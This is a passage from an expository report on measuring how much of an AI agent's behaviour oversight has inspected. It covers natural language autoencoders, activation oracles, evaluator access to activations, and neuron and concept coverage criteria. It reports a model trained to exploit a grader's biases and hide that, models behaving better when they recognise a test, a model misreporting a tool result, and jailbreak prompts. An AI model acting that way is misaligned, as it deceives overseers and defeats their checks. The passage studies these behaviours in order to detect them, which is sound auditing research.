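Starting from plain copies didn't work, because the verbaliser had never been given an internal state in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise many snippets of text, focusing on what a model would be attending to at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the state at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce the state from the summary. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verbaliser to write descriptions that the reconstructor could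 use, while the reconstructor learned to rebuild states from those descriptions. This raised the final scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The two models could in principle have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

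A bigger problem is that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. They are more reliable on themes than on details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. People can check these claims against the text, but they have no such record for checking a claim that the model was planning to deceive a grader, and the error rate for claims of that kind is unknown.

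There is some evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the model. In the description of the model's state at the line break of the "grab it" couplet, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse. They rebuilt vectors from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool was most useful for suggesting explanations that people could then check in other ways. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers untranslated. In the case of the rigged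 tool, the descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Attribution graphs supported the claim that the model had worked out the answer in advance.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a controlled test in which researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of an automatic grader, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability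 tools. This is a large improvement, but more than four in five audits using the autoencoders still missed the motive.

The layer mattered too. Descriptions of states from just before the model's midpoint explicitly mentioned the grader's biases, while descriptions of states from two-thirds of the way up mentioned particular habits but not what connected them. So someone could examine a state carefully and still miss the most important thing about the model because they picked the wrong layer. A score of 0.7 also means that the description leaves out 30% of the variance, and nobody knows whether that part matters for safety.

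Cost limits how many states the company can examine this way. At 500 tokens per description, describing the state at every token of a 100,000-token episode would take 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. But describing one state for each of the 20,000 test actions would take 10 million tokens, which is affordable, and another model could grade the descriptions. When the researchers used such a grader to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, the grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

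A company could therefore have had a machine read descriptions of all 20,000 states while people had read only 600 transcripts. Its standards could then no longer be ranked on a single scale from loose to strict, so it would have to report both what was examined (the output, the transcript or the state) and whether a person or a machine examined it.

### Asking questions about a state

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's internal states, such as "Is the model uncertain about something?" Karvonen and colleagues introduced the current version in 2025 and trained it on about a million examples. Around 60,000 were questions with known answers and 300,000 involved recovering a model's hidden instructions. The other 600,000 involved identifying words before or after a given point in a text.

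*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that many of an activation oracle's apparently correct answers only paraphrased nearby text. A person could have done the same by reading the transcript, without access to the model. The oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge. On topics that Chinese models censor, it did as well or better when the researchers gave it no internal states.

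*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the same experiments, reports that a judge model rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which is true of almost any model doing mathematics. Specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was thinking about how many eggs two hens had laid.

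In one experiment, researchers gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, then had it process exactly the same words in both cases. The model's internal states still differed, because in one case it lacked information it needed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle, the tool being tested, gave the same answer about whether information was missing. If a tool can't distinguish two different states when the nearby text is the same, examining a state with it adds nothing to reading the transcript. The company should run a test like this on any tool before counting its results as inspection of internal states.

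The oracles did better on tasks close to their training. They detected a small change that researchers had made to a model's activations before its effect was visible in the text. They also identified why a model had changed its answer, choosing correctly from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text, although there were only 15 questions. The study attributes the failures mostly to how the oracles were trained and predicts that better training could fix them.

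Natural language autoencoders avoid one of these problems because investigators don't ask them questions. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may guess yes from the question alone, but an autoencoder gets no such hint. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbaliser is also a full language model and could infer things that aren't in the state.

Simpler tools can fabricate less. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off a state, so it can't invent a story about that state. In the oracle experiments, a probe was better at detecting when a model had changed its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of 77% against 55% to 60% for the oracle. But the researchers tested the probe on the same examples they trained it on, so its score is probably too high. The Jacobian lens uses one linear map per layer to read concepts from a state,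 and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Sparse autoencoders break a state into features. All of these tools need little enough compute to run on far more states, but a probe finds only the property it was trained to find.

Anthropic already uses some of this research outside audits. Lindsey reports that tools which translate internal activity into text underlie monitors the company runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful as a second check if it catches some failures that a transcript reader misses. It is harder to justify counting a state as inspected based on such a tool alone, because a false reassurance would make every similar state look safe too.

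### Who can look inside

All these tools need the model's activations, which outside evaluators of closed models mostly can't get. These evaluators usually have black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Tests run this way can't meet the strictest standard of inspection, however many there are. With open-weight models, anyone with enough computing power can examine the internal states, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several of these models.

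Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that outside evaluators should get activations, raw written reasoning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Its main reason is that models may behave better when they recognise a test (evaluation awareness), and they don't always write down that they have recognised it. It also says outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already includes activations, where appropriate, in what it considers adequate access for in-house evaluators.

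Apollo Research evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from the change, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Developers worry about theft of their models and trade secrets. Apollo Research responds that evaluators could work in isolated environments, though researchers still have to settle the details.

These proposals would let an outsider inspect the states that arise in tests, but a coverage figure also needs states from real use, which aren't on Apollo Research's list. Evaluators who work inside the developer might get access to both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn,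 2026) mentions a first pilot with OpenAI and lists claims that such evaluators should test. The first claim, that monitors run in every setting where the developer uses its agents internally, is about coverage of settings rather than internal states.

Sometimes even a model's developer can't inspect its internal states. Henry notes that METR couldn't query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Nothing in the published reports suggests that anyone examined that model's internal states. A company can guard against this by saving states while the model is still running. At 8,000 numbers per state and two bytes per number, the accounts company's 20,000 chosen states would take 320 megabytes, while saving the state at every layer and token would take about 3 petabytes. The company would also have to train its verbaliser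 before retiring the model, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of that model.

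## Neuron coverage and whether it finds faults

Once the accounts company has decided which test episodes count as inspected, it needs a unit for measuring coverage within them. The oldest such unit for neural networks is the neuron, a small part of the network that takes numbers from the previous layer and outputs one number, its activation. Researchers developed most neuron coverage criteria between 2017 and 2023, largely on image classifiers, some of which had only a few dozen neurons. Studies of large language models came later, and their results are mostly discouraging.

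### One layer and four tests

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* as an alternative to ordinary code coverage. In most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

A made-up layer of three neurons, A, B and C, is enough to show how the main criteria work. Suppose that each neuron's activation stayed between −2 and 4 on the training data, and that a neuron D in the next layer computes A + B + C − 2. Four tests give these values:

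| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that exceed a threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons above t on some test) / (all neurons)

(The formula in *DeepXplore* requires a neuron to exceed t on every test, which contradicts the definition in words just before it.) With a threshold of 0, test 3 alone covers all three neurons in the layer, so coverage is 100%. With a threshold of 2, neuron C no longer counts and coverage falls to 67%. The result depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

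Counting neurons one at a time also misses combinations. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces and has one neuron for noses and another for red things. Ordinary faces activate the first and red cars activate the second, so both count as covered, but the network could still mistake a red-nosed clown for a car. An accounts agent might similarly mishandle an emailed invoice from a new payee if the tests included new payees and emailed invoices but never both at once. Covering combinations quickly becomes impractical. If 8,000 neurons can each be on or off, there are about 128 million ways to pick two and set them, and 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to set them all.

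Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer units based on the range of values each neuron takes on the training data. For k-multisection coverage, they divide this range into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached) / (k × number of neurons)

With k = 3, the sections in the example run from −2 to 0, from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4. The tests reach two of A's sections, one of B's and two of C's, which makes 5 out of 9, or 56%. B's value of 5 in test 3 doesn't count because it lies above the training range.

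Two other criteria count exactly such values. Boundary coverage gives every neuron two units, one above its training range and one below:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above + neurons pushed below) / (2 × number of neurons)

Only B goes above its range and no neuron goes below, so the result is 1/6, or 17%. Strong-activation coverage counts only the upper side, so it is 1/3, or 33%. A high score isn't obviously good. A set of everyday payments that resembled the training data would score close to zero on both criteria, however carefully someone had examined it.

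Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. For k = 1, neuron A is the most active in tests 1 and 4, and neuron B in tests 2 and 3. Neuron C is never the most active, so the tests cover two of the three neurons, or 67%.

Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests to show each condition changing a decision by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron changes sign between the tests, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron changes sign as well:

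sign-sign coverage = (pairs covered by some two tests) / (all pairs in adjacent layers)

Between tests 1 and 2, only A changes sign in the first layer, and D changes from 1 to −3, so these tests cover the pair A–D. Between tests 1 and 4, only C changes sign in the first layer, but D stays positive, so they don't cover C–D. B never changes sign. The tests therefore cover one of the three pairs, which gives 33% sign-sign coverage, although their neuron coverage is 100%. Sun and colleagues prove that tests with full sign-sign coverage always have full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero.

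Such a strict criterion is hard to use on a large model. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of neuron criteria on transformers, left out sign-sign coverage because comparing every test with every other takes too much computation. The company's 20,000 episodes would make about 200 million pairs. Two real payment records would also almost never differ in the sign of exactly one neuron out of thousands. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by having an algorithm construct suitable images, but an algorithm can't change a word in an invoice by a tiny fraction, as it can a pixel.

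The last criterion, called NLC (short for neural coverage), has no units to count. Yuan and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to avoid arbitrary thresholds and to take account of how neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, review it critically. It uses covariance, which is the average product of two neurons' deviations from their own means. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons,

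NLC = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

and the figure for the whole network is the sum over its layers. In the example, the variances of A, B and C are 3, 3 and 1. Each of the three pairs has a covariance of 1, and the double sum includes each pair twice. NLC is therefore (7 + 6)/9 = 1.44, which is not a share of anything.

### Three properties of a coverage criterion

Kim and colleagues argue that any coverage criterion should have three properties. Adding tests should never lower the figure, because a new test can't undo what earlier tests exercised. If f is the criterion, and the test set Y contains every test in X, then

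f(X) ≤ f(Y)

The order of the tests shouldn't matter either. The figure should also have a known upper bound, so that testers can set a target and tell how far they are from it.

Criteria that count units have all three properties automatically. A unit stays counted once a test has exercised it, the order of the tests doesn't change the final count, and coverage can't exceed 100%. NLC has no upper bound. The value its plain formula gives can also fall when someone adds tests, and the result of the version that prevents this depends on the order of the tests.

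In an example from the review, two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and proposed ignoring any test that would lower the variance, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if +10 and −10 come first, because the procedure discards the other two tests, and 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, because it keeps all four.

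The effect also shows up in real networks. Kim and colleagues shuffled standard sets of test images 20 times and recalculated NLC each time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the lowest result was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A 10% rise in NLC from one release to the next might therefore come only from running the tests in a different order.

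Adding up the layers causes another problem, because activations vary much more in some layers than in others. In every network Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the total gave almost no information about the rest of the network. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

They also suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the activations spread over, but they acknowledge that this would share NLC's basic faults. For the accounts company, the determinant would also be exactly zero whatever the transcripts contain. A set of n tests can spread over at most n − 1 dimensions, and people have read only 600 transcripts, while the layer has 8,000 neurons.

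An inspected region should have the same properties. If the region consists of all points within a fixed distance of an inspected state, examining more episodes can only enlarge it. If the company instead fits a mean and a covariance to its inspected states, examining another thousand routine payments could shrink the region around them and exclude an unusual payment that someone had already examined.

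### The evidence from image classifiers

Pei and colleagues built a tool that searched for inputs with high neuron coverage, and it found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left on a road scene, but turned right and hit the guard rail when the tool darkened the picture slightly. These errors can't be credited to coverage alone, because the search tried both to activate new neurons and to make several networks trained for the same job disagree. Disagreement is itself a sign that at least one network is wrong. Pei and colleagues write that high neuron coverage by itself may not produce many errors.

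Ma and colleagues took a more direct approach by adding adversarial images to ordinary test sets. An adversarial image is one altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, adding one kind of adversarial image raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and k-multisection coverage (with 10,000 sections per neuron) from 39.7% to 52.3%. Ma and colleagues concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects.

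But the additions had doubled the test set to 20,000 images, and 10,000 new images that the network classified correctly might have raised coverage just as much. A larger test set usually exercises more units and finds more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found can rise together even if coverage has no bearing on faults. A fair comparison therefore has to keep the number of tests fixed.

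Later studies of image classifiers were less favourable. According to Kim and colleagues, several found that higher coverage doesn't always go with better models. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs and could correlate negatively with finding faults. Ren and colleagues cite a 2019 paper whose title gives its result, *There Is Limited Correlation Between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that prioritising tests by coverage was neither effective nor efficient, though the paper was promoting a rival method.

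A plausible explanation for the negative correlation is that once a test set has activated the common neurons, bizarre inputs may be the easiest way to activate the rest. A tester who pursues the last few per cent of coverage then spends less time on the realistic inputs that cause most failures in use.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether test sets assumed to be weak find fewer faults. They made 101 copies of an image classifier with deliberate faults like those developers might introduce by mistake. They then compared ordinary test images with versions that carried adversarial changes too small to alter the original network's answers. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that the altered images make a weaker test. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty copies and the altered ones 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it counts against the assumption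 that they must be worse.

Ordinary software has the same problem. The payment function that confused "or" with "and" passed two tests that together gave 100% branch coverage. A single test with a known payee and no approval would have exposed the bug, though it gives only 50% branch coverage. Kim and colleagues note that no theory guarantees that tests meeting a stricter coverage criterion find more faults, and that studies have not settled the question. Engineers still use code coverage because a line that no test has run is an obvious gap. To be useful in the same way, neuron coverage has to identify gaps that matter.

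### Ordinary questions and jailbreaks

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried five criteria on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured activations at the last token of the prompt, much as the accounts company would at the last token before a tool call, and at each of about ten tokens after it. In the larger models, the differences between kinds of prompt shrank as the answer went on.

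They began with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of those questions or 500 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get past a model's safety training. A useful criterion should barely change with the paraphrases and rise clearly with the jailbreaks. Neuron coverage did so in the attention part of the layers, where it grew by an average of 3.16% with the paraphrases and 15.23% with the jailbreaks, relative to its value on the original questions. In the MLP, the other main part of each layer, which processes each token separately, the jailbreaks raised it by only 2.96%.

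Another criterion, which counted the different patterns formed by the most active neuron in each layer, failed completely. In the attention part, adding 500 paraphrases to 1,500 prompts raised the number of patterns by 33%, and adding 500 jailbreaks raised it by the same amount, so nearly every prompt must have had its own pattern. Ma and colleagues found the same problem in large image classifiers, where 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns. With units this fine, two internal states count as the same only if they match exactly, so nearly every new input looks unfamiliar, even a routine payment.

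The rise of 15.23% could come from the harmful content of jailbreak prompts or from their unusual form, since they often contain long templates and strange instructions. The study had no set of equally strange harmless prompts, so it can't separate the two explanations. Two of its results suggest that the unusual form matters. Harmful requests without a template raised neuron coverage in the attention part by only about 6% on average. The jailbreaks also raised it in the two models that had no safety training to get past, and Zhou and colleagues say the unusual templates may be part of the reason.

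Neuron counts can still be useful in a detector. The study trained a small classifier on the number of active neurons in the attention part of each layer, and it distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an average accuracy of 93.61%. But in one 12-billion-parameter model, it mistook about 18% of the ordinary questions from an unfamiliar dataset for jailbreaks. At that rate, a similar detector would flag about 900 of the company's 5,000 payments and deletions even if nothing was wrong. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of attacks, so its accuracy isn't evidence that a coverage figure would reveal faults nobody had labelled.

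### Errors compared with harmless typos

Ren and colleagues supplied the comparison that the earlier studies lacked. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. In the noise version, they changed characters or words without changing the model's answer. In the error version, an attack program made similar changes until the answer was wrong. In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't affect its judgement, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

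Adding the errors to the original texts raised coverage only slightly more than adding the same number of noise versions, whereas the difference should be large if coverage responds to faults. In models built like today's chatbots, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the noise and 22.1 with the errors. Averaged over all the criteria and models, the errors added 0.32% more coverage than the noise according to the abstract, or 0.28% according to the results section, so nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new.

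The small difference isn't simply chance, since 16 of the 26 comparisons in which coverage had room to change were statistically significant. One larger effect appeared in the chatbot-like models, where neuron coverage with a high threshold rose by 1.9 points with the noise and 4.1 points with the errors. But a tester who saw coverage rise by 4 points couldn't tell whether the new tests contained errors or just more harmless typos.

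This result is worse for oversight than a failure to find faults alone. The company wants to judge a new payment using evidence from a similar payment it has inspected. If correct and incorrect answers exercise nearly the same units, a new payment could exercise only covered units and still get a wrong answer.

Some of the criteria also approached 100% too early to be informative. With a low threshold, 2,500 texts from a single category activated 99.9% of the neurons in BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters. Adding texts from a second category could raise coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points. Sun and colleagues had already noted that a few training images can be enough to reach 100% neuron coverage in an image classifier. Raising the threshold or dividing each neuron's range more finely delays the problem, but someone has to tune these settings for each model. Zhou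 and colleagues, for example, used thresholds from 0.1 to 50 for their four models.

Coverage did somewhat better as a guide for generating tests. Ren and colleagues randomly altered 1,000 texts to make 10,000 new ones, of which 1,589 caused errors. They then repeated the process but kept altering the texts that had raised coverage. The search produced 1,604 errors when guided by neuron coverage alone, barely more than random alteration. Boundary coverage gave 1,815, and a combination of neuron, boundary and strong-activation coverage gave 2,045. The combination's error rate was 4.56 percentage points higher than that of random alteration, as the abstract reports, which amounts to about 29% more errors. The introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match the results. The combined search took about four and a half minutes of extra computing time on the classification tasks and just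 over two hours on tasks where the models wrote text.

So a weak signal can be useful when a program can apply it thousands of times and check each result. The company could use coverage this way to look for payments that its agent gets wrong, but the final coverage figure wouldn't show that the search had found most of them.

All of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. The largest model Ren and colleagues studied has 7 billion parameters. They found similar patterns in models from 110 million parameters up to that size, which gives some reason to expect the same in larger models. However, nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier agent that works through long tasks.

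### Coverage as a measure of variety

Supporters of neuron coverage can reply that its proper purpose is to measure how varied the tests are, not to find faults. A set of tests made up entirely of strange cases might expose many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested, a point Kim and colleagues make against studies that expect adversarial images to score higher than ordinary ones. On this view, people need other methods to find out whether the model behaves well on the tests. This claim is more modest than the one Ma and colleagues made in 2018, but it suits oversight better, because the company already has graders and readers to judge each episode.

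Ren and colleagues found some evidence that coverage criteria measure the variety of a test set. They compared 5,000 different texts with two sets of near-copies, made by repeatedly making small changes to a few texts. One set of near-copies was the same size as the original set, and the other was larger. A measure of variety should rank the original texts highest, then the larger set of near-copies, then the smaller one. On classification tasks, the criteria gave this order in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model. In Llama-2, for instance, boundary coverage was 45.0%, 36.2% and 26.3%, respectively. When tasks in which the models wrote text were included, the order was right in 44 of 55 cases.

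They also tested whether coverage reflects the balance of categories. A set with 2,500 texts from each of two categories should score higher than 5,000 texts from one, and those 5,000 should score higher than 2,500 from the same category. The scores followed this order in 30 of 33 cases. Most of the failures in both experiments came from NLC and from neuron coverage with low thresholds.

The first of these experiments follows a design by Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues dispute that design, arguing that near-copies of a few inputs don't necessarily produce less varied activations in the network. They compared how often activations of different sizes occurred in an image classifier on a full test set and on sets built from 100 images with random noise added. When they picked the 100 images at random, the activations were distributed almost as in the full set. The distribution was very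 different only when all 100 came from a single cluster of similar images. The experiment on categories avoids this objection, because texts from a second category add variety on any reasonable definition.

Even a good measure of variety would not answer the company's question, because it describes only the tests. A varied set of tests could include nothing like the payments the agent actually makes. To measure oversight coverage with neuron criteria, the company would have to convert the criteria's units into an inspected region and count how many of the 5,000 logged states fall inside it.

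Neuron ranges offer a simple way to do that. Ma and colleagues say that a network is in its "major function region" when every neuron is within the range it had on the training data. Zhou and colleagues consider finding these ranges too slow for a large language model, because it requires running all the training data through the model. But the company could use the ranges from its inspected states instead. The inspected region would then be a box, and a payment would count as covered if all its activations fell inside.

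The trouble is the number of neurons. Suppose that real payments come from exactly the same distribution as n inspected ones. For any one neuron, the new value is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 values, and it is outside the range only if it comes first or last. The chance of that is

2 / (n + 1)

With 20,000 inspected states, the chance that a given neuron is out of range in a new state is about 1 in 10,000. Each state has 8,000 neurons, so on average 0.8 of them would be out of range. If the neurons varied independently, only about 45% of payments would be inside the box, with every neuron in range, even though the tests represented real use perfectly. With the 600 states from transcripts that people have read, about 27 neurons would be out of range on average, and practically no payment would count as covered.

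Real neurons don't vary independently, so more payments would fall inside the box than this suggests. The company could also allow a few neurons to be out of range, but it would need to decide how many. A payment might also be just inside the range on 8,000 neurons and still combine their values in a way that no test did. The box also has the clown problem.

It is also unclear what counts as a neuron in a transformer. Ren and colleagues include four sets of values from each layer: two from the attention part, and the intermediate and final values of the MLP. The model applies a fixed nonlinear function to each intermediate MLP value separately, so each of these values has its own role. The final values go straight into the residual stream, whose coordinates have no built-in meaning. Rotating the stream as Elhage and colleagues describe would change which coordinates exceed a threshold, so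 it could change a model's neuron coverage without changing its behaviour.

Ren and colleagues also average each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. This is reasonable for news items and pairs of questions, most of which fit into 128 tokens. In an agent's record of 100,000 tokens, the activation at the token just before a payment would contribute only 0.001% of the average, so two episodes that differed only at that token would have almost the same average.

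## Coverage of learned concepts

Neuron coverage rises with almost any new text, including text with harmless typos. One explanation is that neurons are the wrong unit to count. A 2023 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. A test set containing only cats would cover this neuron without testing its response to cars. Features could be a better unit, because a good set would have separate features for cat faces and car fronts.

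### From a state to a list of features

Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an internal state x into a list z, with one activation for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder tries to rebuild the state from that list:

z = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz

Training adjusts the numbers in E, b and D to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

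The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second is a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most entries of the list to zero. Suppose a state has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild the state with activations of 3 and 4, which total 7. The third can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5. Both versions rebuild the state exactly, but the one with a single feature has the smaller penalty.

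Real dictionaries often have tens of thousands of features, and a given state activates a small fraction of them. A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. An evaluator can count the active features as covered, much as a software tester counts the lines of code that a test ran.

### Directions taken from harmful prompts

*RACC* gets its concepts in a simpler way, without training a dictionary. It starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over a benchmark's categories of harm. It runs these through the model and records the internal states at four middle layers, 15 to 18 out of 32. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these states differ most from one another, and the method keeps the top 64. If μ is the average calibration state and vⱼ is one of the directions, a test prompt with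 internal state h gets the score

fⱼ = vⱼ · (h − μ)

Some directions are easy to interpret. In one model, the prompts with the highest scores on one direction asked how to make a crossbow or a spear at home. Six criteria then measure how well a set of tests covers the 64 directions. Each is a share of the items it counts:

| Criterion | Concerns | Counts an item as covered when |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Single concepts | Some test scores above 5 on the direction |
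| Top-k feature coverage | Single concepts | The direction is among the two strongest for some test |
| Feature intensity coverage | Single concepts | Some test's score falls in the band (ten bands per direction) |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Combinations | Some test falls in the cluster (32 clusters of calibration prompts) |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Combinations | One test scores above 2.5 on both directions of the pair |
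| Cluster boundary coverage | Combinations | Some test assigned to the cluster lies more than 8 from its centre |

The study tested the criteria on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. It used harmful prompts from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic, and enlarged each test set in four ways, always by the same number of prompts. The table gives the average increase in coverage across the three models, relative to the original test set. The neuron figures are averages of five neuron-level criteria.

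| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

Adding harmless prompts raised the neuron coverage figures more than adding jailbreaks did, so those figures are useless for judging a set of safety tests. *RACC* ranked the four additions sensibly, partly because its directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, and a cooking question is unlikely to score highly on any of them.

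The criteria can also help choose tests. In one experiment, half of the candidate prompts were paraphrases or harmless instructions, and each criterion was used to pick the batches that would raise its coverage most. After half of the SorryBench batches had been picked, about 75% of the prompts chosen with the single-concept criteria were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria. Random choice would give about 50%.

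For the accounts company, however, a measure that ignores harmless prompts would be seriously flawed. "Pay the attached invoice" is a harmless request, but the agent could pay the wrong amount or the wrong person. The company needs to know whether it has inspected ordinary payments, and a measure calibrated on harmful prompts would hardly count them.

In another experiment, the researchers sorted ten categories of harm into five pairs and calibrated the method on one pair at a time. They then measured coverage for test sets of 100 prompts, each set drawn from two categories. Compared with sets whose categories were both in the calibration pair, average coverage was 10.13% lower when one category was outside it and 25.10% lower when both were. The researchers present this as evidence that the criteria respond to the concepts they were calibrated on. But it also means that the choice of known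 harms determines in advance what can count as uncovered. If the calibration prompts contain nothing about duplicate payments, a set of tests can reach 100% coverage without including any, and no uncovered item will reveal the omission.

The coverage figure also depends on the threshold. For Vicuna on SorryBench, the original test set covered 72% of the directions at a threshold of 3, 52% at 5 and 20% at 8. According to the study's text, adding jailbreaks raises scores on the single-concept criteria more than adding extra harmful prompts does, whatever the settings. Its results for this model and benchmark show the opposite at every setting except one, where neither addition changed the score.

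### Features that real use has and the tests lack

A reference set from real use would avoid the need to list harms in advance. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use a reference set in this way, though for choosing training data. Their measure, Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), starts with a sparse autoencoder and a language model that selects the features relevant to a task. A feature is active in a text if its highest activation on any token exceeds a threshold. If P is the set of relevant features active at least once in the reference data, and Q is the same for the data under examination, then

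FAC = |Q| / |P|

missing features = P \ Q

where |P| is the number of features in P, and P \ Q contains the features that are in P but not in Q.

Li and colleagues use the missing features to write new training examples. For each feature, a language model writes candidate texts from the feature's label, and the autoencoder identifies one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. The language model then writes more texts using this pair as a guide, and the researchers keep those that activate the feature strongly enough. A model trained on 2,000 of these examples followed instructions about as well as one trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method. FAC had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained models' performance on downstream tasks.

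That correlation doesn't establish that FAC is a good measure of evaluations. Broader training data unsurprisingly improves performance, because training on examples of a feature changes the model. Testing the same feature changes the model only after someone finds a fault and corrects it. The list of missing features is still useful, because the company could use the same procedure to write the missing test episodes.

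To apply FAC to oversight, the company would use its 5,000 real payments and deletions as the reference set and the 600 episodes that people read as the data under examination. It would also have to change how it decides that a feature is active. Taking the highest activation over all tokens suits short texts, but a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would almost certainly appear somewhere in an episode of 100,000 tokens. The company should therefore use only the state just before each tool call. Suppose that the dictionary has seven relevant features:

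| Feature | Real actions with it (of 5,000) | Inspected tests with it (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Known supplier | 4,200 | 510 |
| Attached invoice | 3,900 | 480 |
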